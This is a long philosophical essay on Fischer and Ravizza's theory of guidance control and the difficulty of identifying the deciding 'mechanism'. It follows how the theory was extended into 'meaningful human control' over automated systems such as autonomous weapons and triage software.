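# What counts as the deciding mechanism when guidance control is applied to human-machine systems

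## What is guidance control, and why does it test a mechanism and not a person?

Guidance control is a philosophical account of the control people need over their actions to be morally responsible for them. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set it out most fully in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. On their account, a person has guidance control of an action when the process that produces it, which they call a mechanism, is the person's own and responds to reasons. They had individual humans in mind, but other theorists have since used the account to explain *meaningful human control*, which means enough control over an automated system for humans to remain responsible for what it does.

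In an invented case, software in a hospital emergency department ranks arriving patients by urgency, using their age, their vital signs and a complaint that a clerk picks from a menu. A nurse then confirms or changes each ranking. Hospital policy requires a written justification for every change, and on a busy night the nurse has about twenty seconds per patient. A woman comes in with jaw pain and nausea, which can be signs of a heart attack. The menu has no entry for jaw pain, so the clerk picks "dental". The software puts her near the bottom of the list, the nurse confirms the ranking, and two hours later the woman collapses in the waiting room.

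It is unclear what decided that she should wait. It may have been the nurse, the nurse and the software together, or a larger arrangement that includes the people who wrote the menu and the policy. Guidance control provides a test for responsibility, but we have to know what to test before we can use it here.

### Frankfurt's case

The theory grew out of an argument about free will. Most philosophers once thought it obvious that people are responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt (1969) argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* that this principle is false. He observed that circumstances that leave a person no alternative usually also bring the action about, as when a hypnotist's suggestion makes the subject act and rules out every other course. But circumstances can rule out every alternative and still play no part in what the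 person does.

In Frankfurt's best-known example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would prefer not to reveal his intentions, so he waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Jones is going to decide the wrong way, Black will use a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of the brain to make him do what Black wants. Black can tell in advance, perhaps because Jones's face always twitches before one choice and never before the other. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing. Frankfurt left the action unspecified, but in the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004), Jones shoots a man named Smith.

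Jones could not have done otherwise, because Black would have made him shoot. Yet Jones seems just as responsible for the shooting as he would have been without Black. Philosophers call Black a *counterfactual intervener*, someone who does nothing in the actual events but would have acted if they had started to go differently.

Some critics reply that Jones did have a small alternative, since his face might have twitched. Fischer calls this a "flicker of freedom" and argues in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* (2006) that it is too slight to matter. If a man is not responsible because he has no alternatives, it is very hard to believe that the bare possibility of an involuntary blush that would set off an intervention could make him responsible. Fischer admits that this does not settle the matter, and the debate over Frankfurt's example has no clear winner. He also points to other arguments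 for the same conclusion, so his theory does not rest on Frankfurt's example alone.

From such cases Fischer concluded that the word "control" covers two different things. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, illustrates the difference with two car journeys. On the first, a driver in a sound car turns right but could have turned left. On the second, the driver turns right in the same way, but the steering has a fault he doesn't know about, which would have made the car veer right if he had tried to go any other way. He never tries, so the fault has no effect. Both drivers guide the car to the right, which Fischer calls *guidance control*. Only the first has the power to guide it elsewhere, which Fischer calls *regulative control*. Fischer holds that responsibility requires only guidance control. To judge Jones or the second driver, we should therefore look at the *actual sequence*, the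 events that led to the action, and not at whether he could have done otherwise.

### From the person to the mechanism

Something in the actual sequence must distinguish Jones from a man who fires a gun during a seizure. For Fischer it is responsiveness to reasons, or roughly, whether Jones would have acted differently had there been good reason to. But this test gives the wrong result if we apply it to Jones himself. Suppose that a moment before firing he had learned that Smith was his lost brother, which would normally have made him lower the gun. With Black there, he would still have fired. Jones, taken as a whole person in his actual situation, does not respond even to this reason. The test would therefore excuse him, yet Frankfurt's example is convincing precisely because we do not want to excuse him.

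Fischer's way out is to test something narrower than the person, namely whatever it was about Jones's agency that in fact produced the shot. That was ordinary practical reasoning. Had Black stepped in, the shot would have come from something else, such as electronic stimulation of the brain, and Fischer counts this as a different mechanism. So when we ask what Jones's mechanism would have done with a better reason in front of it, we leave Black out of the picture, because his intervention would have displaced the mechanism we are asking about. Ordinary reasoning, left to run, would have led Jones to lower the gun. The mechanism responds to reasons even though the man, with Black behind him, does not. (Philosophers disagree about how far this treatment of interveners extends, and an automatic safety device makes the disagreement a practical one.)

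Fischer uses "mechanism" to mean roughly the "way" in which an action comes about, without implying a distinct object inside the agent. He assumes that people can at least recognise clear cases of the same mechanism and of different ones. We imagine other situations to identify a disposition of the process that actually operated, not to show that the agent had another option. Similarly, we can tell that a lump of sugar in a dry, sealed jar is soluble by thinking about what would happen in water, even though nothing in the jar can dissolve it.

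Not everyone agrees that the theory needs mechanisms. Carl Ginet proposed testing the agent "as he actually was", with the dispositions he had while the intervener stood idle. Fischer found the idea attractive but doubted that it escapes the difficulty, since we would then need to say which features make up the agent as he actually was. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carolina Sartorio does without mechanisms by counting absences among the causes of an action. On her view, the absence of a strong reason against firing is part of what caused Jones to fire. Ginet's proposal handles the case of Black, but it helps less in the emergency department, where we are unsure whether the test should include anything besides the nurse.

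### How responsive the mechanism must be

According to the full definition in *A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008), an agent exercises guidance control of an action if and only if the action comes from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. The requirement is moderate because, if the mechanism had to respond to every good reason, nobody who knowingly did wrong would count as responsible, since knowing wrongdoers fail to act on a good reason. If responding to a single reason were enough, a person with a quite insane pattern of responses would qualify.

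Fischer and Ravizza find the middle by splitting responsiveness in two:

- **Regular receptivity** concerns recognising reasons. There must be possible situations in which the same kind of mechanism operates, there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the agent recognises it. Together these situations must form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons must be moral ones.
- **Weak reactivity** concerns acting on reasons. There must be at least one possible situation in which the same kind of mechanism operates and the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and, for that reason, does otherwise. The reason need not be a moral one.

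The supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* gives the example of Matilda, who is waltzing and enjoying herself. She would not stop for $100, but she needs money and would stop for $1,000 or more. This is a sane pattern of responses. If she would stop for $1,000 but not for $1,001 or any other sum, we would doubt that she was acting from a suitably responsive mechanism. Now suppose someone tells her that her mother has been badly hurt and needs her. Matilda sees that she ought to go but keeps dancing, so she is receptive to this reason but does not react to it. She is still responsible for staying, because she recognises a moral reason and because the same mechanism would have led her to stop for $1,000.

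That last step depends on the most disputed claim in the theory, that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason can react to any. Alfred Mele tested this claim with the example of Fred, an agoraphobe who has not left his house in ten years but would leave if it caught fire. Under the theory's definition, Fred is responsible for staying in, which seems harsh. Fischer replied that he could accept a stronger reactivity condition without giving up anything central, though he did not say exactly how strong.

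Receptivity also has a gap. Todd and Tognazzini describe a man called Tony who recognises everyone's pain except *yours* as a reason not to slap them. He slaps you to amuse his friends. His mechanism satisfies both conditions, since it handles nearly everybody's pain correctly and the theory does not require perfection. Yet he could not have recognised your pain as a reason, and that was the reason that mattered. If we reply that his pattern is too odd to be understandable, we also have to excuse him for slapping people whose pain he does recognise. The most direct repair that Todd and Tognazzini consider is to require that the agent be able to recognise the reason actually present. This seems right, and it is especially relevant to systems that work well over a wide range of inputs but cannot register one particular kind.

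### Ownership and tracing

A mechanism could respond to reasons beautifully and still not belong to the person who acts from it. Someone might have installed it by secret brain stimulation or brainwashing. Fischer and Ravizza therefore add ownership: the agent must have *taken responsibility* for the kind of mechanism in question. Fischer quotes the three conditions from the 1998 book. In outline:

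1. The agent sees himself as the source of his behaviour, in that his choices and actions have effects in the world.
2. He accepts that he is a fair target for attitudes such as resentment and gratitude because of how he uses this power.
3. His view of himself in these two respects rests, in an appropriate way, on evidence.

People normally acquire such beliefs through a moral upbringing, so ownership depends on a person's history as well as the moment of action. A sailor who knows that his rudder is broken fails the first condition for the boat's course. The second condition has drawn more criticism. Mele imagined Phil, a normal adult who has been persuaded by philosophical argument that nobody is a fair target for such attitudes. Taken literally, the theory implies that Phil is not responsible for his actions, but it seems wrong that he could escape responsibility just by changing his mind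 about himself. Fischer was willing to drop the second condition and keep the other two.

History also matters when a person lacks control at the moment of harm. In *The Truth about Tracing*, Fischer and Tognazzini (2009) describe Dan, who gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian because his reflexes are impaired. When he hits the pedestrian, he lacks the control that responsibility requires. But his responsibility for the death *traces* back to his drinking, because he controlled that and could reasonably be expected to know where it might lead. Both conditions are necessary. Drinking is a separate action with its own mechanism, so tracing applies the same test at an earlier point.

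Manuel Vargas has argued that the requirement of foresight is often not met. In his example, Jeff sets out at fifteen to become a jerk because jerks seem to do well with girls. Decades later, he dismisses a group of employees with casual cruelty, which no fifteen-year-old could have foreseen. Fischer and Tognazzini answer that Jeff only had to be able to foresee that his new character would lead him to treat some people badly at some time. This is persuasive about Jeff, but it leaves open how vague the foreseen outcome may be. Whoever wrote the hospital's menu could surely have foreseen that it would some day fail some patient, but it is not obvious that such a general expectation makes that person responsible for this particular failure.

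### Running the test

Put together, the test of responsiveness has four steps:

1. Pick out the mechanism that actually produced the action.
2. Hold that kind of mechanism fixed, and leave out anything that would have replaced it.
3. Vary the reasons, by imagining situations in which there was sufficient reason to do otherwise.
4. See what happens: whether the agent recognises those reasons in an understandable pattern, and whether in at least one situation the agent acts on them.

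Ownership is a further check on the same mechanism. If the mechanism fails, there may still be an earlier action to trace back to.

In the emergency department case, the result depends on which mechanism we hold fixed while we change the facts. If it is the nurse's own clinical judgement, it passes, because the nurse would have moved the woman up the list if she had been grey and sweating, or had mentioned that her father died young of a heart attack. Suppose instead that the mechanism is the routine that actually ran that night, in which the nurse spends twenty seconds checking a ranking that the software has computed from the menu. Nothing the woman says about her father reaches the software, and the nurse, with the next patient waiting, may well confirm the same ranking. But if the clerk had been able to enter "chest pain", the ranking would have changed and the nurse would have confirmed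 the new one. This mechanism responds to many reasons but misses the one that mattered, much as Tony does, so whether it passes depends on whether we accept Todd and Tognazzini's repair. If the mechanism includes the hospital's way of reviewing its own procedures, we have to vary different reasons, such as a run of complaints about missed heart attacks, and the result depends on whether managers would have rewritten the menu.

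The woman, the nurse, the software and the events of that night are the same throughout. Only the choice of mechanism at step one has changed, and the later steps cannot correct it because they take the mechanism as given. Fischer and Ravizza rely on intuition to make this choice, and critics object that they offer no principle for it. Until we identify the mechanism, we cannot tell what to hold fixed or which reasons to vary.

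## Why is it hard to pick out the mechanism even for one person?

The nurse in the emergency department works with software, a menu and a hospital policy, so people could disagree about what decided the woman's place in the queue. The same difficulty arises even when one person acts alone. In their 1998 book, Fischer and Ravizza presuppose that "for each act, there is an intuitively natural mechanism" to assess (quoted in Taylor 2016, *Remixed Responsibility*), but they give no rule for finding it.

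The philosopher Michael Bratman asked Fischer and Ravizza how they told one mechanism from another. In *Replies* (2000), they called the question difficult but fair and admitted that they had no well worked-out theory. They had picked out mechanisms in ways that seemed natural to them and tried to be consistent. They invited readers to check whether they had succeeded, and to judge the whole theory by how well it handled hard cases.

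### Grain, contents and sameness

To pick out a mechanism, we have to make three decisions. One is about *grain*, or how finely to describe the process. When Jones shoots Smith, we can describe the process that led to the shot as practical reasoning, as practical reasoning about an enemy, or as practical reasoning about an enemy, done late at night with a headache. All three descriptions are true, but they place the process in different kinds, and the test requires us to hold the kind fixed.

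We also have to decide on the *contents* of the mechanism. Jones may be angry. If his anger is part of the mechanism, we must keep him angry while we vary his reasons. If it is only something the mechanism responds to, we may imagine him calm as well, and a calm Jones might have lowered the gun much more readily. (Philosophers of science have a test for what counts as part of a mechanism, though they designed it for things like cells and brains.)

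The last difficulty is *sameness*, or deciding whether the process in an imagined situation is the one that actually ran. The same question comes up when a person or a piece of software has learned something since the last occasion.

Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. For example, two people can agree that the mechanism is entirely inside Jones's head but disagree about whether it would have been the same mechanism if he had been sober.

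### Brown and Plezu

In one of Fischer and Ravizza's own examples, it is hard to tell whether the mechanism stays the same. Brown takes Plezu, a highly pleasurable drug that keeps him on the sofa for hours. Taylor describes the drug as non-addictive, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Brown as an addict. The puzzle requires only that he finds Plezu very hard to refuse. He turns it down only when he has a strong reason, and then only because the reason gives him "considerably more energy or focus".

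Suppose Brown takes the drug Plezu on Monday although he knows it will cost him his job. If he had learned that the dose would kill him, he would have felt a surge of energy and refused. Whether he had guidance control on Monday depends on how we describe the process behind that imagined refusal.

| How we count | What the refusal tells us | Result for Monday |
|---|---|---|
| One mechanism, and reactivity is all of a piece | Brown's mechanism could also have reacted to the loss of his job | He meets the reactivity condition |
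| Two mechanisms, one of which runs only with the surge | Nothing about Monday's mechanism | He fails the condition |
| One mechanism that reacts only to strong reasons | His mechanism can react to death but perhaps not to the loss of a job | He meets the condition as written, but it no longer shows that he could have acted on the reason he had |

Fischer and Ravizza choose two mechanisms, but Michael McKenna objected in 2001 that nothing in the example supports this choice over a single mechanism that reacts only to strong reasons. His objection seems right, because Brown, the drug and the surge are the same on every row of the table, and no further fact about him shows which row to use.

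Fischer and Ravizza have a motive for resisting McKenna's description, because they want people to be responsible even if determinism is true and the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. If determinism is true, Brown will take the drug again when we put him back in exactly the same circumstances with the same reason. Fischer and Ravizza therefore cannot require him to react to that reason in those circumstances. They have to infer that he could have done so from his reaction to some other reason, and the inference fails if his mechanism reacts only to strong reasons. Even when the inference works, we blame a person for ignoring one reason and show that he had enough control by pointing to different reasons that he would have acted on. McKenna and Paul Russell have both pointed out this odd result, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

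### Why the exact brain state does not help

According to Taylor, McKenna argued that we could not hold a mechanism fixed if we defined it by its exact physical state in the brain, as we might in the hope that neuroscience could settle the matter. To test Brown, we have to imagine him learning that the dose is deadly, which changes his brain. If the exact state is the mechanism, he then has a new one. The same goes for any other new reason he might recognise, so we can't learn anything about the mechanism he really had from imagined situations, and even the most thoughtful person would fail the test.

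The phrase "reasons-responsive mechanism" combines two ways of talking about people. Hu (2020), in *Reasons-Responsiveness, Action and Control*, borrows Wilfrid Sellars's distinction between an everyday picture of human agency, made up of motives, choices and reasons, and a scientific picture, made up of causes, laws and mechanisms. Taylor thinks that responsiveness to reasons belongs to a large-scale description and disappears if we describe only the smallest physical parts. She concludes that Fischer and Ravizza's intuitive approach looks better by comparison.

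She is right that we need a coarser description than the brain state, but there are many, and some are too coarse. R. Jay Wallace bases responsibility on a person's general powers of reflective self-control. Taylor objects that people still have these powers under hypnosis, when we would not hold them responsible. Wallace can say that the powers are not operating then, but he too then has to look at which process produced the action. Taylor suggests that a mechanism is a particular instance of a person's general power to respond to reasons. This excludes hypnosis, but it doesn't help with Brown, because his surrender on Monday and his imagined refusal could both be instances of the same general power.

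### The generality problem

The theory of knowledge has a similar problem. According to process reliabilism, a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, ask which process has to be reliable. In their example, Smith, who knows a lot about trees, looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple. Light reaches her eyes, a series of events follows in her brain, and she comes to believe that there is a maple near the house.

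When Smith identifies a tree by its leaves through a pane of glass, the particular series of events that produces her belief happens only once, so it has no success rate. Only types of process can be reliable, and this series belongs to endlessly many types. It is a case of forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable, and of judging a tree by its characteristic leaves, which is more reliable. It is also a case of identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which people generally do badly. Until reliabilists say which type matters, their theory has no implications for whether Smith's belief is justified.

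Conee and Feldman hold that a solution must follow a general principle. If someone explains horse races by saying that "the suitable type" of horse wins, but decides which type was suitable only after seeing each result, we have learned nothing about racing. A solution must also sort beliefs plausibly, without simply restating the verdict in other words. Recognising only two types of process, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", would break this last requirement.

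They find no candidate that meets these conditions. Everyday types are too broad, because a quick glance is enough to see that there is a tree in the garden but not to count its leaves. Habits also fail, because Smith may use several at once, or none, as when she happens to notice a cardinal on a branch. Natural kinds are too numerous, since the same process is electrochemical, organic, perceptual and visual.

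Much of this also applies to guidance control. Brown's deliberation on Monday happens only once, and we have to assign it to a kind before we can say what it would have done in other situations. If we decide that he has two mechanisms because we already think he should be excused, our count of mechanisms can't support that verdict. Fischer says of other hard cases that moral responsibility is messy around the edges, but that reply isn't enough here. Conee and Feldman allow a principle to be vague, and require only that it give an answer wherever there is a definite fact to capture.

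The comparison is imperfect, however. Reliability is a proportion, so a broader type may be more reliable or less. Weak reactivity requires only one suitable situation, and every situation that counted before still counts when we broaden the kind, so a mechanism can gain reactivity but never lose it. Coarse descriptions therefore make this condition easier to meet. Receptivity is less predictable, because extra situations can either complete an understandable pattern or spoil it. All this applies only when we describe the same process more coarsely. If we add parts to the mechanism, such as the hospital's software, we are describing a different process, which may respond to more reasons or to fewer.

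Guidance control also has a constraint that reliabilism lacks. Its ownership condition requires the mechanism to be of a kind that people can recognise in themselves, at least roughly. This rules out very technical descriptions but leaves many ordinary ones.

The most important difference is that Conee and Feldman take the series of events that produced Smith's belief as given and argue only about its type, whereas in the emergency department, which events belong to the series is itself in dispute. We do not know whether the software's calculation was a stage of the deciding process or finished before that process began. A perfect solution to the generality problem would let us classify a process once we had marked it out, but we would still have to work out where it starts and stops.

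### How far intuition can take us

Jones's own deliberation is intuitively easy to tell apart from an intervention by Black. Fischer and Ravizza think it fairly clear that ordinary practical reasoning is different in kind from reasoning in which someone has implanted crucial inputs or processes them by direct electronic manipulation.

Bratman tested this with the case of Judith, a peaceful woman in whom scientists secretly implant a strong but not irresistible desire to be violent. She attacks a friend. Bratman thinks she is culpable for giving in to the desire, but Fischer and Ravizza think she is not responsible, because she has never taken responsibility for the "manipulation mechanism" that produced the attack.

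This mechanism is hard to specify. If we identify it by how the desire now works in Judith, it may be no different from the mechanism in someone who developed a violent desire naturally. If we identify it by its history, an operation that ended before she began to deliberate becomes part of what we are testing. Bratman argued that neither specification would do, and Fischer and Ravizza did not supply a precise one. They also let the origin of an input affect which kind of mechanism is operating, so we can no longer cleanly separate a mechanism from its inputs.

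Their treatment of drastic reasons doesn't look consistent either. They hold Judith's mechanism fixed when they say that she would have resisted if that had been the only way to save the earth from nuclear annihilation. Likewise, they argue that because Fred, the agoraphobe, would leave his house in a fire, his ordinary mechanism could have responded to his daughter's wedding. (They soften this by adding that Fred is responsible for staying at home but probably not blameworthy.) Yet when Brown would respond only to a strong reason, they say that a different mechanism would be at work. They attribute the difference to Brown's extra energy, but a raging fire would presumably give Fred extra energy too.

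They do separate Fred from people whose urges are irresistible. But whether Brown's urge is irresistible depends on whether the surge belongs to his ordinary mechanism, which is what we were trying to find out.

Fischer later suggested "spheres of responsiveness", in which a reaction to a very extreme reason falls in an outer sphere and may not show enough responsiveness for responsibility. This seems a better way to excuse Brown, because we could say that a single mechanism responds too little instead of inventing a second one to get the verdict we want. We could treat Fred in the same way. Fischer concedes that the borders of the spheres may be hard to draw, but the dispute would then be about how much responsiveness is enough.

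### Fixing desires and values

Ishtiyaque Haji gives a more definite account in his 1998 book *Moral Appraisability*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds fixed the desire that immediately leads to the action and the agent's *evaluative scheme*, roughly the framework of values by which the agent judges what to do. He counts a desire in another situation as the same if it has the same *motivational base*, meaning all the positive and negative factors that give it its strength.

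A severe addict's desire has such a strong base that it gives way only to reasons like the fear of immediate death. Haji can therefore say that the addict acts from a different sort of mechanism than a normal person does, and that this mechanism responds to too few reasons for the addict to act freely. This is the result Fischer and Ravizza wanted for Brown, but Haji reaches it by stating a difference between addicts and other people. Fischer and Ravizza could adopt Haji's proposal without giving up their general approach.

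The motivational base raises a difficulty, though. Suppose Brown learns that the dose is deadly and his desire for it weakens. If the base includes everything that strengthens or weakens the desire, his new fear has changed the base, and by Haji's rule he now has a different desire. We would then be close to the problem with brain states, since varying the reasons in the test would change the mechanism we are trying to hold fixed. Haji could avoid this by treating the fear as a separate desire that competes with the first, but then he needs a way to tell a competing desire from a negative factor in the base.

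His proposal also assumes that the mechanism consists of one person's psychology, which is reasonable for Brown. If we applied the proposal to the nurse, we would hold her desires and values fixed and treat the software as part of her surroundings, without having argued for leaving it out of the mechanism.

### Testing the person instead

Perhaps the difficulty comes from talking about mechanisms at all. In *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, Brink and Nelkin (2013) take their account of responsiveness from Fischer and Ravizza but apply it to the agent, because they think responsibility and excuses depend on the agent's capacities, not those of her mechanisms. They cite other defences of this approach by McKenna, the critic of the Brown example, and by Nelkin.

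On their view, a responsible person needs *normative competence*: the ability to tell right from wrong and the ability to act accordingly. She is competent if she has these abilities, even if she uses them badly. She also needs *situational control*, which means that nothing outside her deprives her of a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. Coercion, for example, may deprive a competent person of this opportunity.

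We could then ask how well Brown can recognise and act on reasons, without counting his mechanisms. Brink and Nelkin treat responsiveness as a matter of degree, so he may have too little of it, although they leave the exact threshold to further work. This is an improvement, but Frankfurt's example is harder for them. To say that Jones has the capacity to respond and that Black would only stop him from using it, they must distinguish what belongs to Jones from what belongs to his situation. Fischer raised much the same worry about Ginet's proposal to test "the agent as he actually was".

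The agent-based view gives a sensible account of the nurse. She is competent, but with twenty seconds per patient and a ranking based on the wrong complaint, she may not have had a fair opportunity to notice the heart attack. We can say this without deciding whether the software is part of any mechanism. But this account only addresses whether we should blame her. To know whether the arrangement that kept the woman waiting was able to respond to reasons, we have to say what the arrangement includes, which is the boundary problem again.

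### A chip against weakness of will

Judith's implant was secret, so Fischer and Ravizza could deny that the resulting mechanism was her own. They cannot say this about every implant, because they allow that someone might later discover a secretly implanted mechanism, accept it and become responsible for what it leads her to do. In *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (akrasia is weakness of will, or acting against one's own better judgement), Ovenden (2018) describes an agent who acts intentionally, through a process that responds suitably to reasons and that the agent has already taken responsibility for. Yet intuitively this process does not guide the action. Ovenden concludes that Fischer and Ravizza's conditions are not sufficient for guidance control, assuming that having such control means actually guiding what one does.

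An invented example shows the difficulty. A woman often decides to work but watches television instead. She has a chip fitted that detects what she has judged best and makes her do it whenever her resolve fails. If her reasons change, her judgement changes, and so does what the chip makes her do. She understands how it works and accepts responsibility for the results. If the mechanism is her judgement together with the chip, it passes both parts of the test. If the mechanism is only her unaided practical reasoning, then her action comes from something else on the evenings when the chip steps in, much as Jones's would have if Black had intervened.

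Neither mechanism is obviously the "intuitively natural" one. The chip carries out her decision, which is a reason to include it. But it does so just when she would have failed to act on that decision herself, which is a reason to doubt that she guides the action. Fischer and Ravizza could count any electronic processing as a different kind of mechanism, but that would not let them deny that she guides the action, because she has taken responsibility for that kind too. They would have to accept that she guides it or add a further condition. If that condition excluded the chip merely because it is artificial, they would need to explain whether a pill that strengthened her resolve should be treated differently and, if so, why.

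## How did machines come to be counted as part of the mechanism, and what does that change?

The chip in the last example was in one woman's head and did only what she had already judged best. Autonomous weapons raise a harder problem because, once launched, they select and attack targets without further human action. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) reports that Article 36, a non-governmental organisation, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, and that diplomats at the United Nations were debating it a year later. Most of the diplomats wanted such control but did not agree on what it was, and Liu and Xu find that no definition is universally accepted yet.

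Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, turned to Fischer and Ravizza's theory for an account of meaningful human control. They argued that having a human present is not enough for control. Someone whose job is to push a button whenever a light goes on is "in the loop" but has no real say in what happens. Even a person who makes a large causal difference may lack the time, knowledge or capacity to respond well. Guidance control seemed to offer a way to distinguish control from mere causation. It also doesn't base responsibility on any special human power to escape causation, so people can remain responsible when part of a decision is handed to a machine.

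### From the person to the system

The step that brings machines into the mechanism takes up a single paragraph of their paper. We can set it out as follows:

1. Fischer and Ravizza mainly consider mechanisms within one person's mind or brain.
2. An influential part of cognitive science holds that the mind extends beyond the brain, into the body and its surroundings.
3. So we may, and should, apply the idea of control on a larger scale that takes in artefacts and engineered systems.
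4. If we treat autonomous systems as "part of the decision-making mechanisms through which human agents carry out actions", Fischer and Ravizza's conditions can tell us when humans control what those systems do.

The last line is conditional, and only the second line supports the "if". Whether minds extend into devices is debated, but even if they do, the usual examples involve a tool that has become part of one person's thinking. An autonomous weapon has programmers, a crew and a commander, and it isn't part of any one person's thinking in that way. The extended mind thesis therefore gives us a reason to include things outside the head in the mechanism, but no way to decide which ones.

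The step also changes what people are supposed to control. In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, a person controls an action, and the mechanism is how she does it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask whether humans control a *system*, but they count the human operators as part of it. The same people can therefore be both controllers and parts of what they control.

In their defence, they wanted design requirements for engineers and policymakers, and they called guidance control a promising starting point whatever its merits as a theory of responsibility. So it seems fair to judge the decision to count machines as part of the mechanism mostly by the tests it produces.

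### Tracking and tracing

*Tracking* replaces reasons-responsiveness. A system is under meaningful human control only if it responds, in a way we can demonstrate and verify, to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. This requirement applies however many layers of software and equipment separate the human from the final effect.

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if her belief would have been different had the facts been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate it with software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave the right answers, but only because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would have labeled a husky in snow a wolf, so it was tracking snow. A weapon has to track both the facts, such as whether there are children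 at the target, and the reasons of the people who use it, who would call off the attack if there were.

The tracking condition may demand more than guidance control does. Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, compares a different idea of Nozick's, "tracking value", to *strong* reasons-responsiveness, in which the agent would act on a sufficient reason if there were one. Guidance control requires only moderate reasons-responsiveness. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for "sufficient" responsiveness and leave the threshold to be set for each purpose. A high threshold makes sense for a weapon, since the aim is to prevent harm. But then a weapon's failure to meet the tracking condition would not necessarily show that its users lacked the control that responsibility requires.

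*Tracing* takes the place of ownership. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must meet both of these conditions:

- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame or praise them for what it does.

Tracing requires the same person to understand what the system can do and to accept responsibility for its use. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits well but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. Each condition is met by someone in the organisation, but nobody meets both, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

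Their condition combines ownership with the idea we used to judge Dan, the drunk driver. Dan's responsibility traced back to his own earlier choice, but in a human-machine system responsibility may trace back to someone else. They discuss a pilot whose aircraft's automatic systems prevent him from avoiding a collision. If he could have checked beforehand whether the systems would let him do his job, and didn't, responsibility may trace back to that failure. But no pilot can check everything, and if he reasonably relied on engineers or inspectors who did their work badly, it may trace back to them.

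Translating ownership into tracing drops the requirement that the agent have taken responsibility for her own mechanism. A stranger who is merely in a position to understand the mechanism can satisfy tracing. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, adds that the framework is deliberately vague about how much understanding is enough. Knowing how the system usually behaves might be enough, or expert knowledge of its inner logic might be needed.

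Treating a machine as part of the mechanism doesn't require claiming that the machine itself is responsible. Battaglia's *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems* draws two conditions of autonomy from Fischer and Ravizza's theory that only persons can properly satisfy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could agree, because they treat the machine as part of a mechanism and look for a human to answer for it.

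### Whose reasons, and how large a system?

The definition of tracking requires only that the reasons be human. A system may meet it without responding to its operator's reasons, provided it sufficiently tracks those of other people along the chain, such as designers or legislators. Kozlovski imagines a passenger in a self-driving car who wants to be home in time for a football match and doesn't mind going slightly over the speed limit. The car should take account of both his wishes and traffic law. Kozlovski calls it a primary challenge to decide whose reasons count, which of their reasons count, and what to do when they conflict.

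Whether a weapon satisfies the tracking condition can depend on which reasons it is supposed to track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with critics that current autonomous weapons probably fail the condition, partly because they cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires. But they also describe a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway, to gain an advantage from an unlawful attack. They say this weapon satisfies the condition because it responds to her reasons. It may be no better at following legal reasoning than the weapons that fail, but the relevant reasons are now the commander's rather than the law's. They accept this result because they regard control as necessary for good behaviour, not as a guarantee of it. The result also makes the commander clearly culpable, which seems right.

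They are no more definite about where the system ends. At one point it consists of the operators and the equipment, including the interfaces that help people decide. Later they count social and legal rules as a necessary component too. They even suggest that we could keep a car that cannot cope with cyclists under meaningful human control by giving it a separate lane. The layout of the road would then help to make the system responsive. Kozlovski includes the traffic environment and the surrounding legal and political infrastructure in the system. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) aims to bring order to a growing number of seemingly divergent proposals for applying meaningful human control.

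We can compare three ways of drawing the line:

- The **operator boundary** takes in the operator alone and treats the machine as an instrument or as part of the surroundings.
- The **operator-machine boundary** takes in the operator together with the software and the interface.
- The **organisational boundary** takes in both of these together with the people who design the system, train its users and regulate it.

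The widest boundary has practical appeal. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* points to the developers of an autonomous weapon and the campaign planner who authorised its use in a particular area. If we look only at the operator, we may overlook earlier chances to build in control. This is a good reason to supervise developers and planners, but it doesn't yet show that the mechanism extends that far upstream, which is a separate problem.

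### Acting through a machine

Fischer and Ravizza's account could already treat machines as outside the mechanism. In *Responsibility for Consequences*, a chapter of their 1998 book, they mention the captain of the Exxon Valdez, an oil tanker. He was presumably responsible for how he steered, but people mostly want to know whether he was responsible for the huge oil slick that followed.

To answer such questions, they divide the events into two stages. The inner stage is the mechanism that leads to a bodily movement, and it must be moderately reasons-responsive. The outer stage is the process that leads from the movement to a result in the world, and it has only to be *sensitive* to the movement. In the version that Fischer published in 1997, an agent moves her body in way *B* through a mechanism of type *M*, and this causes a result *C* through a process of type *P*. The whole sequence is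 responsive if and only if there is some other movement, *B\**, such that:

1. In some possible situation, a mechanism of type *M* operates, the agent has a reason to do *B\**, and she does it.
2. If she did *B\**, a process of type *P* operated, and no new triggering event occurred, *C* would not happen.

A triggering event is one that would start a causal chain leading to *C*, as Black's intervention would have started one leading to Smith's death. Fischer notes that the formula is only approximate, because its first condition leaves out part of what moderate reasons-responsiveness requires.

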